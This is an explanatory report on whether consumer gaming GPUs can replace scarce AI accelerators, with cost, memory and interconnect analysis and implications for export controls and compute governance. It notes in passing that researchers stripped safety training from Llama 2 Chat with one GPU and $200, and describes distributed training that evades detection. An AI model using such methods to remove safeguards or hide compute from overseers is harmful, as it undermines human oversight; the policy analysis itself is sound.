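# Can commodity hardware replace scarce AI accelerators? Techniques, limits and consequences for compute governance

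## Why access to AI chips became a point of control

Compute governance means steering the development of artificial intelligence (AI) by controlling or monitoring the hardware it runs on. The most important hardware is the accelerator, a chip built for AI work in data centres, such as Nvidia's H100 or H200. The United States has restricted exports of the most capable accelerators to China since October 2022, and the European Union attaches extra obligations to AI models trained with more than a set amount of computing power, or compute. Rules are much lighter for commodity hardware, meaning gaming graphics cards and desktop computers. US export controls largely exempt gaming cards, according to the IAPS think-tank report *Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?*, although some of these cards also suit compute-heavy work. Proposals for monitoring AI generally leave out consumer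 hardware too, as *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) notes in passing.

The exemption rests on the engineering assumption that little other hardware can do the work of accelerators. If a buyer cannot get accelerators, what can gaming cards and desktops do instead, and how much extra money and time would that take?

In *Puro-2B*, Luo, Cui and colleagues (2026) at Tsinghua University in Beijing explain that policy and cost put Nvidia's newest data-centre chips out of their reach. They instead trained a language model from scratch on RTX 5090 gaming cards, using 24 at first and later 96. The model has two billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned) and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, or word fragments. The run took 17.6 days and 22,514 card-hours, and the group puts its cost at about $6,900. The model's average score on fifteen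 benchmarks is higher than that of Qwen2-1.5B, an open Chinese model of similar size, and close to that of Qwen2-1.5B's successor. The group calculates that an RTX 5090 gives about 2.7 times as much arithmetic per dollar as Nvidia's H200 data-centre chip.

That ratio may be misleading. The H200's price of $4.00 an hour comes from a public rental site, while the gaming card's $0.31 is the group's own hardware and electricity costs spread over five years, so the comparison is between renting and owning (though some private providers did confirm similar rates). The $6,900 also leaves out failed runs, preliminary experiments, data preparation, networking and salaries. The model is also small, and training it took about 1.7 × 10²² arithmetic operations (FLOP) by the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token. Patel and Singh (2026), in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*,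 put Meta's Llama 3 70B, a 2024 model, at 6.3 × 10²⁴, some 370 times as much.

### What each stage of AI work demands

A chip running an AI model fetches numbers from memory and calculates with them, and whichever is slower limits its speed. In the roofline model, which Patel and Singh use throughout their review, the attainable rate is the smaller of two quantities: the chip's peak arithmetic rate, and its memory bandwidth (bytes read per second) multiplied by the number of operations the task performs on each byte. If a task performs too few operations per byte for the second quantity to reach the first, faster arithmetic doesn't speed it up. The two are equal at roughly 200 operations per byte on an H200 and about 116 on an RTX 5090, based on the 16-bit specifications that Luo and colleagues list.

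Memory capacity and interconnect also matter once models get large. Memory capacity determines whether a model fits on the chip, and interconnect, the links over which chips exchange data, determines how well many chips can share one job.

Luo and colleagues carried out pre-training, the stage in which a model processes an enormous fixed body of text, predicts each next token, and has its weights corrected slightly after every batch. Because the chip handles thousands of tokens at once, it uses each weight it fetches in many calculations, so arithmetic is the main demand on the chip itself. Training also takes up a lot of memory, which has to hold the corrections, the optimiser's running records and many intermediate results alongside the weights.

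No single chip can hold a large model in training, so developers divide the work among many chips, and the data those chips must exchange depends on how the work is divided. *Agora* (2026), a paper on training over the internet, describes the main methods. In data parallelism, each machine reads different text, and all the machines must then combine their corrections to the model, known as gradients. Pipeline parallelism gives each machine a few layers of the model and passes intermediate results from one machine to the next. Tensor parallelism splits individual layers across machines, which must then exchange data within every layer. Luo and colleagues avoided tensor parallelism for this reason, because they had only slow links between their cards.

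When chips pool their gradients, each chip must wait for the slowest. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) describes a cluster of 63 servers with eight accelerators each, where one slow server stalls the entire job. At this scale, communication limits training more than peak arithmetic speed does, as engineers found on the Swiss supercomputer Alps. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (2026) reports that they needed considerable tuning to reach about 80% scaling efficiency on 4,096 chips. According to *Agora*, conventional pre-training therefore assumes fast links in a known layout, identical chips, and a stable pool of machines under one operator. Even with all of these in place, Meta's training of Llama 3 405B suffered 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days.

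Fine-tuning repeats the same calculation on a much smaller set of worked examples. The amount of arithmetic falls with the amount of data, but the model is as large as before, so the likely obstacle for a gaming card is memory capacity.

In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a batch of tasks, a checker or a second model scores the attempts, and the trainer adjusts the weights to favour whatever scored well. The updated model then produces new attempts, called rollouts, and the cycle repeats. Generating rollouts usually takes most of the time. In *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues (2026) found that it took 49% of the time in each training step on their own workload and 58% on a version with longer answers, and they cite earlier measurements of 70% to more than 90%. *SortedRL* (2026) identifies memory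 bandwidth as the main constraint on generating rollouts. In its cost estimates, the research group Epoch AI assumes that pre-training uses 15–35% of a chip's peak arithmetic throughput and reinforcement learning only 5–20%.

This helps a buyer with weak links between machines, because each machine can generate rollouts independently. The machines still need the updated weights, and if the trainer waits for every rollout, a few very long ones leave the other machines idle. Letting the machines continue without waiting avoids this, but the model then learns from rollouts generated by an outdated version of itself.

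Inference, or running a finished model, has two phases. In prefill, the chip reads the whole prompt in parallel, which resembles training and is limited mainly by how fast the chip can do arithmetic. In decode, it writes the answer one token at a time and must read the weights again for each token. When the chip serves one user with 16-bit weights, decode performs about one operation per byte read, roughly a hundredth of the RTX 5090's break-even point. The maximum decode speed is therefore the chip's memory bandwidth divided by the size of the model. An eight-billion-parameter model takes up 16 gigabytes, so an RTX 5090, which reads 1.8 terabytes a second, can write at most about 112 tokens a second, and an H200 about 300. A 70-billion-parameter model takes up 140 gigabytes, which just fits on an H200 but is more than four times what an RTX 5090 holds.

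Serving many users together lets a chip use each reading of the weights for many answers, which occupies arithmetic units that would otherwise sit idle. Splitting a model over several chips solves the capacity problem, but makes performance depend on the links between them again. Ma and Patterson (2026), in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, observe that the messages in decode are small and frequent, so the delay on each matters more than the link's bandwidth.

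### The argument for governing chips

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes the standard case for treating compute as a point of control. The report, by nineteen authors from OpenAI, universities and policy institutes, argues that compute matters because developers who used more of it reliably got better models. The amount used to train notable models doubled about every six months and grew 350-million-fold in thirteen years. The report also argues that governments can control compute because of four properties.

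AI compute is detectable because a cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts and occupies an industrial building that needs permits and a grid connection. It is excludable because whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it. Nobody can do that with a published algorithm, as the US government found in the 1970s when it tried to restrict the RSA encryption method. Compute is quantifiable because an inspector can count chips and look up their speed. Finally, very few firms can make the chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates most of the world's advanced AI chips, using lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML builds. Nvidia designed over 90% of data-centre GPUs when the report appeared.

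Sastry and colleagues rate compute "high" on all four counts and rate no other input (data, algorithms or talent) "high" on any of them. These ratings are judgements, not measurements, but ownership of compute has since become more concentrated, which supports them. According to Epoch AI, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

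Chips have proved harder to withhold than the excludability rating suggests. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025; the middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of the country's compute. Since January 2026 the US government has also been willing to license H200s for China under a cap tied to US sales, as IAPS's *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s* explains. Regardless of export policy, shortages keep chips from some buyers. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said of customer demand in 2026 that "we are going to be short", according to the policy institute IFP.

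### Where commodity hardware weakens it

Sastry and colleagues deliberately exclude consumer chips from regulation. Data-centre AI chips made up less than 1% of the high-end chips produced in 2022, so rules confined to them would not affect almost everyone's privacy or almost all ordinary business. They acknowledge that nothing fundamental prevents someone from training models on linked gaming cards, and that the performance penalty "may not be significant enough to deter a motivated actor".

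Commodity hardware most weakens excludability, the ability to keep particular buyers from getting chips. Shops sell gaming cards to anyone and have no good way to tell a gamer from a laboratory's purchasing agent. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) lists the ability to stop buyers from aggregating weaker chips as one of the things export controls depend on but do not themselves provide.

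The 96 cards at Tsinghua fill twelve servers and draw about 55 kilowatts at full load, too little for a satellite to detect. A gaming-card cluster of frontier size, however, would be easier to detect than the accelerators it replaced if it stood in one place, because an RTX 5090 needs nearly four times the electricity of an H200 for the same peak arithmetic performance. Spreading the cards across many sites would hide them better. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) describes training methods that cut communication between machines by up to a factor of 500, and warns that these methods make training runs harder to detect and shut down. In early 2024, Sastry and colleagues called massively decentralised training infeasible. By mid-2025, Kryś and colleagues could cite models of around ten billion parameters that developers had pre-trained across continents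 over ordinary internet connections.

Small computing jobs go unnoticed on any hardware. For example, Sastry and colleagues cite researchers who used fine-tuning to remove the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 Chat with one GPU and $200.

AI computing power is also harder to count when it comes from gaming cards. Their speed is as easy to look up as an accelerator's, but most of them run games and nobody keeps a register of their owners. Peak arithmetic speed is also a poor guide to what many cards can do together when memory or the connections between cards are the constraint.

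Of the features that made AI chips a point of control, supplier concentration holds up best when gaming cards replace accelerators, because Nvidia designs those cards too. Nvidia already uses this position by disabling direct transfers between gaming cards in its drivers and by setting licence terms that keep the RTX 5090 off most public rental sites. The Tsinghua group restored the transfers with a modified driver, which suggests that a supplier's leverage is weaker when it depends on software.

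### Three meanings of "substitute"

People who argue about whether gaming cards can replace accelerators often mean different things by "replace". One meaning is equal output per dollar, where the same money buys the same training or the same number of tokens, however long it takes. The RTX 5090 seems to meet that standard for a two-billion-parameter model under the generous accounting described above.

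Matching output per unit of time is harder. At the speed Luo and colleagues reached with 96 cards, the computation used to train Llama 3 70B would take almost eleven years. About 4,200 cards would finish in ninety days if each ran as fast as those 96 did. They would probably run slower, since going from 24 cards to 96 already cut throughput per card by a fifth, as pooling gradients took up more of each step.

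In inference, a delay of a few seconds can matter. *Private LLM Inference on Consumer Blackwell GPUs* (2026) reports that an RTX 5090 running an eight-billion-parameter model began answering a long prompt after 0.45 seconds, while a cheaper RTX 5060 Ti took 9.7 seconds. The difference would be noticeable in a chat but not in an overnight batch job. *Inference economics of language models* (2025) calculates how cost and speed also trade off on the same chip, the H100, so a low price per token means little unless the speed is also known.

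Commodity hardware has equal reach at the largest scale if it can do the biggest jobs at all. Adding machines shortens a run only while the connections between them are fast enough, failures stay manageable and more cards are available. A run of 10²⁶ operations, the reporting threshold in a 2023 US executive order that the next administration revoked, would occupy about 67,000 RTX 5090s for ninety days under the same optimistic assumptions. Kryś and colleagues doubt that scattered hardware will catch up with the leading developers, who can also adopt any technique that reduces communication and apply it to far more chips.

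What counts as replacing an AI accelerator depends on the purpose of the control. A government that wants to keep its best models ahead of a rival's can tolerate cheap substitutes if they can't be used to train models as good as its own. If it wants to keep a particular dangerous capability from everyone, it needs to track the substitutes' output per dollar, because the compute needed for any fixed level of capability falls every year.

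## How gaming cards differ from data-centre accelerators

Nvidia's gaming cards and its data-centre accelerators run the same software, and both do most of their AI work in tensor cores, circuits that multiply small matrices. The two differ in how fast those circuits run, how much memory they have, and how quickly they can pass data between chips.

The first four rows of this table come from Luo and colleagues, who collected the rental prices on 16 August 2026. The last row is based on Nvidia's specifications for Blackwell Ultra, a data-centre chip from 2025. Its 16-bit rate is half of Nvidia's published 8-bit rate. Arithmetic rates are theoretical peaks, and link speeds are totals for both directions.

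| Chip | 16-bit rate (TFLOP/s) | 8-bit rate (TFLOP/s) | Memory (GB) | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | Link between chips (GB/s) | Power (W) | Price per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 5090 | 209.5 | 419 | 32 | 1.8 | 128 | 575 | $0.31 (owned) |
| RTX PRO 6000 | 503.8 | 1,007.6 | 96 | 1.8 | 128 | 600 | $1.89 (rented) |
| A100 | 312 | none | 80 | 2.0 | 600 | 400 | $1.79 (rented) |
| H200 | 989.5 | 1,979 | 141 | 4.8 | 900 | 700 | $4.00 (rented) |
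| Blackwell Ultra | 2,500 | 5,000 | 288 | 8.0 | 1,800 | up to 1,400 | not listed |

The RTX 5090 comes closest to the H200 in memory bandwidth, at 38%. It has 23% of the H200's memory capacity, 21% of its arithmetic throughput and 14% of its link speed. Compared with Blackwell Ultra, it has 23% of the memory bandwidth and 7–11% on the other three measures.

### The balance point

A chip's balance point is the number of operations per byte at which arithmetic and memory bandwidth limit it equally. It is about 116 for the RTX 5090 (209.5 trillion operations a second divided by 1.8 trillion bytes a second), 206 for the H200 and 313 for Blackwell Ultra.

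For language models, the balance point is also roughly a number of tokens. A 16-bit weight takes up two bytes, and the chip performs two operations with it for each token, a multiplication and an addition. Processing 50 tokens together therefore means about 50 operations for every byte of weights. An RTX 5090 needs about 116 tokens in progress at once to keep its arithmetic units busy, and an H200 needs 206. (In practice both need more, because they also have to read and write intermediate results.)

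Decoding for a single user processes one token at a time, so memory bandwidth limits its speed. The gaming card would generate text just as fast with a tenth of its arithmetic throughput, and the H200 is 2.7 times as fast only because it has more bandwidth. A 2,000-token prompt or a training batch is far above both chips' balance points, so arithmetic is the limit and the H200 is 4.7 times as fast, the ratio of the two arithmetic rates. The gaming card has more bandwidth relative to its arithmetic than the H200, so it falls behind least on work limited by bandwidth.

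The RTX 5090 should run at between a fifth and three-eighths of the H200's speed as long as everything fits in its memory, which is slow but tolerable for many purposes. Work stalls when data has to come from outside the card, because the PCIe connection to the rest of the server carries at most 64 gigabytes a second in each direction, 1/28 of the bandwidth of the card's own memory. To stay fully busy, the card would have to perform about 3,300 operations on each byte that arrives this way.

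A 70-billion-parameter model with 16-bit weights takes up 140 gigabytes. The RTX 5090 can hold at most 32 gigabytes of it and has to fetch the other 108 over a slow connection for every token, which takes about 1.7 seconds. An H200 reads the whole model from its own memory in 0.03 seconds. But if the RTX 5090 processes 8,000 tokens for each weight it fetches, as it might in training, the calculations take longer than the transfer and the slow connection may add very little time.

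Small memory can also slow arithmetic. Luo and colleagues found that 8-bit calculations were so fast that they tended to hit the bandwidth limit, especially since their model's layers were narrow. Larger batches would have let the card do more calculation per byte, but too large a batch would have exhausted its 32 gigabytes of memory. The group therefore timed each type of calculation and looked for the smallest batch beyond which speed stopped improving much. With this tuning, their first 24 cards sustained about 73% of theoretical peak.

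### What a dollar buys

Dividing each chip's hourly output by its hourly price gives the following figures.

| Chip | Balance point (operations per byte) | Arithmetic per dollar (10¹⁸ operations) | Memory reads per dollar (petabytes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 5090 | 116 | 2.43 | 20.9 |
| RTX PRO 6000 | 280 | 0.96 | 3.4 |
| A100 | 156 | 0.63 | 4.0 |
| H200 | 206 | 0.89 | 4.3 |
| Blackwell Ultra | 313 | – | – |

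Per dollar, the RTX 5090 provides 2.7 times as much arithmetic as the H200, 4.8 times as much memory bandwidth and nearly three times as much memory, though the memory is split across cards with 32 gigabytes each.

These ratios depend on the figure of $0.31 per card-hour, which Luo and colleagues calculated by dividing the monthly cost of an eight-card server, about $1,763, by eight cards and every hour in the month. If electricity costs ten cents a kilowatt-hour, it accounts for about a fifth of the $0.31 and the hardware for the rest. Writing the hardware off over three years instead of five would reduce the cards' advantage in arithmetic per dollar from 2.7 times to about 1.8. If the cards sat idle half the time over the full five years, it would be about 1.5. If a rental company charged $0.85 an hour, nearly three times the group's own costs, its customers would get no more arithmetic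 per dollar than with an H200.

The RTX PRO 6000 allows a fairer comparison, because it uses the same silicon as the RTX 5090 and its price comes from the same public rental platform as the H200's. Per dollar, it provides only 8% more arithmetic than the H200 and a fifth less bandwidth. This probably understates the case for gaming cards, since the PRO 6000 has three times the RTX 5090's memory and Nvidia sells it to professionals. Still, the comparison suggests that much of the factor of 2.7 comes from the difference between owning and renting.

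An H200 would match the gaming card's arithmetic per dollar if it cost its owner about $1.45 an hour, or roughly $63,000 over five years of constant use. That figure covers the chip, its share of a server and the electricity. Nvidia doesn't usually publish prices for chips of this class, so the comparison is hard to settle. If large buyers pay less than $63,000, as seems likely, the gaming card has no advantage in arithmetic per dollar for anyone free to buy either.

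The figure of 2.7 is therefore reasonable for a laboratory that can own gaming cards but can only rent accelerators, and too high as a general comparison of the hardware. The best evidence that it is not too high is that private providers quoted the group similar rental rates. The figure is also a ratio of theoretical peaks, so a fair test would need the same training run on H200s.

Four-bit arithmetic could increase the gaming card's advantage. The RTX 5090 performs 1,676 trillion 4-bit operations a second, close to the H200's 8-bit rate, and the H200 runs no faster at 4-bit. Nvidia says that a trained model run in its 4-bit format is often within about 1% of its 8-bit accuracy. A buyer who accepts that loss gets about eleven times as many operations per dollar from the gaming card as from a rented H200 running at 8-bit, though the same caveat about prices applies.

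### Limits in the hardware

A gaming card's memory differs from an accelerator's in type as well as size. The RTX 5090 uses GDDR7, ordinary graphics memory, over a connection that Nvidia's *GeForce RTX 5090* page lists as 512 bits wide. Accelerators use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which manufacturers stack in layers and mount right next to the processor. Blackwell Ultra's connection to its HBM is 8,192 bits wide, sixteen times the RTX 5090's width, but it provides only 4.4 times the bandwidth because each GDDR7 line runs more than three times as fast as an HBM line.

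The processors also differ. Chips and Cheese's *Blackwell* describes GB202, the chip in the RTX 5090, as a 750-square-millimetre piece of silicon with 92 billion transistors. Blackwell Ultra joins two very large pieces of silicon and has 208 billion transistors. It also does about twice as much 16-bit arithmetic per transistor as GB202 does in the RTX PRO 6000, presumably in part because GB202 devotes some of its area to graphics.

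The RTX 5090 has no NVLink, Nvidia's fast connection between GPUs, so it has to communicate with other GPUs over PCIe. Nvidia sells its Blackwell Ultra accelerators in racks where NVLink joins 72 chips, with a combined bandwidth of 130 terabytes a second.

Buyers can't fix any of these limits with software, but Nvidia chose some of them. GB202 works with 96 gigabytes of memory in the RTX PRO 6000. NVLink was also once available on gaming cards. *Dissecting the Runtime Performance of the Training, Fine-tuning, and Inference* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) compared three eight-GPU servers, of which the one with RTX 3090s had NVLink and the one with newer RTX 4090s had only PCIe.

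### Limits that Nvidia imposes

Of Nvidia's restrictions, the one on arithmetic matters most for training. A tensor core multiplies pairs of numbers and adds the products to a running total. Training software usually keeps that total in 32 bits even when the numbers have 16 or 8, because rounding a long sum too coarsely loses small contributions. HMC Tech's *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 5090 Full Specs* lists 419 TFLOP/s for 16-bit numbers with 16-bit totals, and 209.5 with 32-bit totals. Luo and colleagues describe the lower rate as an artificial limit.

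The RTX PRO 6000 supports that reading. It has 188 of GB202's processing units enabled, compared with 170 in the RTX 5090, so it should be modestly faster. In 4-bit arithmetic it is 1.2 times as fast, but in 16-bit and 8-bit arithmetic with 32-bit totals it is 2.4 times as fast, twice the expected ratio.

Without this limit, the RTX 5090 would have 42% of the H200's 16-bit arithmetic throughput instead of 21%, and its advantage per dollar would double. Its balance point would rise to 233 operations per byte. Training and reading long prompts could run up to twice as fast, but writing an answer for one user would be no faster. The limit therefore slows training much more than it slows running a finished model.

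Because Nvidia also disables direct transfers, data going from one RTX 5090 to another in the same server normally passes through host memory, which takes two copies. Luo and colleagues measured the difference after they enabled direct transfer:

| Measurement | Through host memory | Direct |
|---|---|---|
| One direction, two cards | 31.5 GB/s | 56 GB/s |
| Both directions, two cards | 32 GB/s | 111 GB/s |
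| Delay | 14.3 microseconds | 0.4 microseconds |
| Pooling data across four cards on one processor | 16.3 GB/s | 46.3 GB/s |
| Pooling data across all eight cards | 14.8 GB/s | 27.3 GB/s |

A similar restriction stops a gaming card from exchanging data directly with the network. Lifting it raised the rate at which 24 cards in three servers could pool data from 8.9 to 19.9 gigabytes a second.

These gains reduce the amount of arithmetic a card could have done while waiting for data. By default, the RTX 5090 could perform about 6,500 operations in the time it takes to exchange one byte with another card. Direct transfer lowers this to about 1,900, compared with a theoretical 1,100 for the H200. This closes most of the gap in the ratio of arithmetic to link speed, although much of that is because the gaming card's arithmetic is so much slower. Its link speed is still only an eighth of the H200's.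 Luo and colleagues also warn that in servers with cheaper processors, heavy direct traffic can cause congestion and be slower than going through host memory.

Older benchmarks need careful reading for the same reason. A known bug forced Zhang and colleagues to turn off direct transfer on their RTX 4090s to get the model-serving software to run, and they note that this may have put the card at a disadvantage. Such results partly reflect the software, so they can change without new hardware.

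The third restriction is legal. The driver licence bars the use of gaming cards in data centres, which keeps the RTX 5090 off most public rental sites. This matters most to someone who needs a thousand cards for a week, because they would have to buy the cards instead of renting them. A group that wants to run its own machines for years loses little. The licence is also only a contract, so the cards still work if the owner ignores it.

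For a government that relies on gaming cards being weak, the hardware limits are the most reliable, because a card with 32 gigabytes of memory and no NVLink stays that way. Of Nvidia's own restrictions, the limit on arithmetic has held up better than the ban on direct transfers. Luo and colleagues trained their model with the arithmetic limit in place.

### Power, errors and breakdowns

RTX 5090s that together match the peak arithmetic of one H200 draw about 2,700 watts, compared with 700 for the H200. The RTX 5090's half-rate arithmetic accounts for a factor of two in that difference. Matching the H200's memory bandwidth takes 2.7 cards and about 1,500 watts, so the power gap is smaller for work that depends on bandwidth. These are rated figures, and actual consumption varies with the job.

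At ten cents a kilowatt-hour, the extra 2,000 watts cost about 20 cents an hour, compared with $4.00 an hour to rent an H200. Few buyers would choose an accelerator for its electricity bill alone. The building's power supply and cooling are more of a problem, because the cards in one eight-card server draw 4.6 kilowatts at full load, not counting the processors and fans.

It is harder to compare how gaming cards and data-centre accelerators handle errors. Bits in memory occasionally flip, and data-centre accelerators come standard with error-correcting memory, which stores extra check bits so that the chip can detect and repair these errors. An uncorrected flip might spoil part of one frame in a game, but during training it can corrupt the model's weights, and the run then continues from the corrupted weights. Nvidia also builds a monitoring system into its Blackwell Ultra accelerators that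 tracks thousands of measurements to predict failures.

Luo and colleagues acknowledge that people generally expect data-centre GPUs to be more stable. Their own run is weak evidence either way, because its 17.6-day duration is the hours of active training divided by the number of cards, which can't be used to work out how much time the group lost to breakdowns.

Replacing H200s with gaming cards would cause more failures even if each card were as reliable as an H200, because the same job needs more cards. Matching the arithmetic throughput of 1,000 H200s takes about 4,700 RTX 5090s, so a job that stops whenever any card fails would stop about 4.7 times as often. This hardly matters for a few dozen cards, or for work that separate machines can do independently, but it becomes a serious problem in large training runs.

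### Is the gap widening?

The gap between gaming cards and the best available data-centre chips is probably widening, and fastest in arithmetic. In *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) at MIT compared the specifications of 102 Nvidia data-centre GPUs. They found that peak 16-bit arithmetic grew by 62% a year between 2007 and 2025, doubling every 1.4 years. Memory size and bandwidth grew by about 23% a year, and launch prices by 15%.

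The study leaves out gaming cards, so the figures for them here come from Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Blackwell architecture deep dive*. The RTX 4090 had 132% more 32-bit graphics throughput than the RTX 3090, and the RTX 5090 had 27% more than the RTX 4090, which together make a factor of 2.9 between 2020 and 2025. Over the same years, Nvidia's best data-centre chip went from the A100's 312 TFLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic to Blackwell Ultra's 2,500, a factor of eight. Graphics arithmetic is only a rough stand-in for tensor arithmetic, but on these numbers the gap between single chips nearly tripled in five years.

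Memory bandwidth is diverging more slowly. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that HBM bandwidth grew by 27% a year, while the bandwidth of graphics memory in data-centre cards grew by about 13%. If both rates continued, the ratio between them would double roughly every six years.

For a buyer with a fixed budget, the gap has grown less, because the best accelerators have become much more expensive. The launch price of each year's top data-centre GPU rose by 23% a year, or 2.8-fold over five years, which is about as much as the gap in arithmetic grew. The price rise would have fully offset that growth only if gaming cards had stayed the same price. Bandwidth per dollar has grown slowly in data-centre GPUs, by 5% a year in those with graphics memory and 8% across the whole range.

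Del Sozzo and colleagues doubt that data-centre chips can keep up this pace. Some of the recent gains came from joining two pieces of silicon into one chip and from using numbers with fewer bits, and both may soon bring diminishing returns. Arithmetic throughput has outgrown memory bandwidth by about a third each year, so the balance point has risen from 156 operations per byte on the A100 to 313 on Blackwell Ultra. Each new accelerator therefore improves least on work limited by memory bandwidth, where gaming cards are already at the smallest disadvantage.

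## Training large models with little GPU memory

Training a model takes about eight times as much memory as storing it. In the usual method, mixed-precision training with the Adam optimiser, most calculations use 16-bit numbers, but the software also keeps 32-bit records for every weight. Adam sets the size of each correction from two running averages, one of the weight's recent gradients and one of their squares. Yang and Wen (2026), in *An Efficient Heterogeneous Co-Design for Fine-Tuning on a Single GPU*, break the total down like this:

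| Item | Bytes per parameter | For 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit weights for calculation | 2 | 16 GB |
| 16-bit gradients | 2 | 16 GB |
| 32-bit master copy of the weights | 4 | 32 GB |
| Adam's two running averages, 32 bits each | 8 | 64 GB |
| Total | 16 | 128 GB |

The master copy is there because a single correction is often so small that rounding to 16 bits would erase it.

These records alone fill the 24 gigabytes of memory on an RTX 4090 at 1.5 billion parameters, and the 32 gigabytes on an RTX 5090 at 2 billion. Eight RTX 4090s have 192 gigabytes in total, which is enough for an eight-billion-parameter model if each card stores an eighth of the records. A 32-billion-parameter model needs 512 gigabytes.

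Activations, the intermediate results of each layer, come on top. A training step starts with a forward pass, in which text goes through the layers from first to last, and continues with a backward pass, which works from the last layer to the first and calculates the gradients. The backward pass needs the activations from the forward pass, so the GPU has to keep them or produce them again. Luo, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Training on Multiple Consumer GPUs with RoundPipe*, give the example of Llama 3.1 8B, which generates 68 gigabytes of activations from one sequence of 16,000 tokens. (They also work at Tsinghua, but are a different group from the one that trained Puro-2B.)

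### Recomputing activations

Activation recomputation saves only the input to each layer. When the backward pass reaches a layer, the GPU repeats that layer's forward calculation to restore the activations that were discarded. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers and represents each token as 4,096 numbers, so the saved inputs for 16,000 tokens take up a little over 4 gigabytes instead of 68. The GPU also needs about 2 gigabytes for the full activations of the layer it is working on.

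In exchange, the GPU does more arithmetic. A forward pass takes about two operations per parameter for each token and a backward pass takes four. Repeating the forward pass raises the total from six to eight, so a run limited by arithmetic loses a quarter of its speed.

Instead of recomputing activations, a training program can send them to host memory and fetch them back, which adds no arithmetic. But Luo, Gao and colleagues found that on an RTX 4090, recomputing a layer was 2.4 to 5.8 times as fast as reloading its activations. Reloading makes more sense on a faster link. PyTorch's *Graph-based CPU Offloading for TorchTitan Frontier Model Training* (2026) describes transfers at about 300 gigabytes a second, some nine times what an RTX 4090's connection can carry. At that speed, freeing 10% of peak memory slowed training by less than 1%, and freeing a third or slightly more slowed it by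 20%.

The last step of the forward pass can use a lot of memory because the model calculates a score for every word fragment in its vocabulary at every position in the text. With a large vocabulary, these scores can take up more memory than all the earlier activations combined. Yang and Wen calculate them in small chunks, which cuts the output layer's memory use by more than 80% with no loss of accuracy or speed.

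### Moving the model to host memory

Recomputation does not reduce the 16 bytes stored per parameter. Most systems handle these by offloading, which keeps some of that data in host memory.

ZeRO-Offload, from 2021, set the pattern for later systems by keeping Adam's records in host memory and updating the weights on the server's ordinary processor (CPU). In each step, the GPU receives the current weights, runs the forward and backward passes, and sends back the gradients. The CPU can handle the update because Adam does only a few operations on each number it reads. Sending all of Adam's records to the GPU and back would take longer than computing the update on the CPU.

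ZeRO-Offload saves memory but wastes GPU time, because the GPU waits while the CPU finishes the update and the new weights arrive. *Fast and Memory Efficient Offload Training Framework with Hybrid XPU Computation* (Yao, Liang and colleagues, 2026) measured this with GPT-2, a small model from 2019. The GPU was idle about a third of the time, and its average utilisation was 63%, compared with more than 80% when everything stayed on the GPU.

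ZeRO-Infinity, also from 2021, added solid-state disks as a further level of storage. Both ZeRO systems use data parallelism, so GPUs working together must constantly exchange weights and gradients. This suits servers with NVLink, but Mobius (2023) found that on gaming cards ZeRO's software spent about 70% of training time on communication. Mobius reduced this traffic by using pipeline parallelism instead, with each card loading its own layers from host memory.

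Newer systems also avoid most of the waiting by working one layer at a time. While the GPU calculates gradients for one layer, the CPU updates the layer the GPU has just finished, and the next layer's weights are being copied to the GPU. The GPU never holds more than a few layers, so the model can be as large as host memory allows, provided its largest layer fits in GPU memory.

### When offloading costs no time

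Offloading slows a run only if the GPU has to wait for data. Suppose a layer has P parameters and the GPU processes T tokens each time it loads that layer. With 16-bit weights, the layer takes up 2P bytes, and the forward pass performs 2PT operations. If the link carries B bytes a second and the GPU performs F operations a second, then:

- the transfer takes 2P / B seconds
- the calculation takes 2PT / F seconds

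The GPU can work on one layer while the next one loads, so the transfer adds no time as long as it takes no longer than the computation. In the forward pass, a GPU that performs F operations per second needs about 2PT / F seconds to process T tokens through a layer with P parameters. Loading the layer's 16-bit weights takes 2P / B seconds at a bandwidth of B bytes per second. P cancels out when the two times are compared, giving the condition T ≥ F / B, so the number of tokens needed doesn't depend on the size of the model.

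An RTX 4090 performs 165 trillion 16-bit operations a second with 32-bit accumulation, and its PCIe 4.0 connection carries at most 32 gigabytes a second in each direction. At those rates, the GPU must process about 5,200 tokens with each 16-bit weight it receives for computation to take as long as the transfer. PCIe 4.0 delivers closer to 26 gigabytes a second in practice, which raises the figure to about 6,300. Training batches are far larger, often hundreds of thousands of tokens, although the GPU may have to process them in portions. Offloading is much harder to use when running a finished model, because decoding processes only one token per user at a time.

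A slower chip needs fewer tokens to keep it busy while the next layer's weights are transferred, because it takes longer to compute each layer. An RTX 5090 on PCIe 5.0 needs about 3,300 tokens, and an H200 on the same link needs about 15,500. Offloading therefore suits gaming cards better than accelerators, at least in this respect.

The backward pass makes transfers easier to hide. With recomputation it does three times as much arithmetic as the forward pass, while the link carries weights in one direction and gradients in the other. But the CPU also has to finish its update in that time, and this turns out to be the tighter limit. Yang and Wen timed a single layer of a 14-billion-parameter model on an RTX 4090, using sequences of 1,024 tokens:

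| Sequences in the batch | GPU backward pass | Sending gradients | CPU update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 170 ms | 22 ms | 175 ms |
| 32 | 340 ms | 25 ms | 195 ms |
| 64 | 660 ms | 25 ms | 195 ms |

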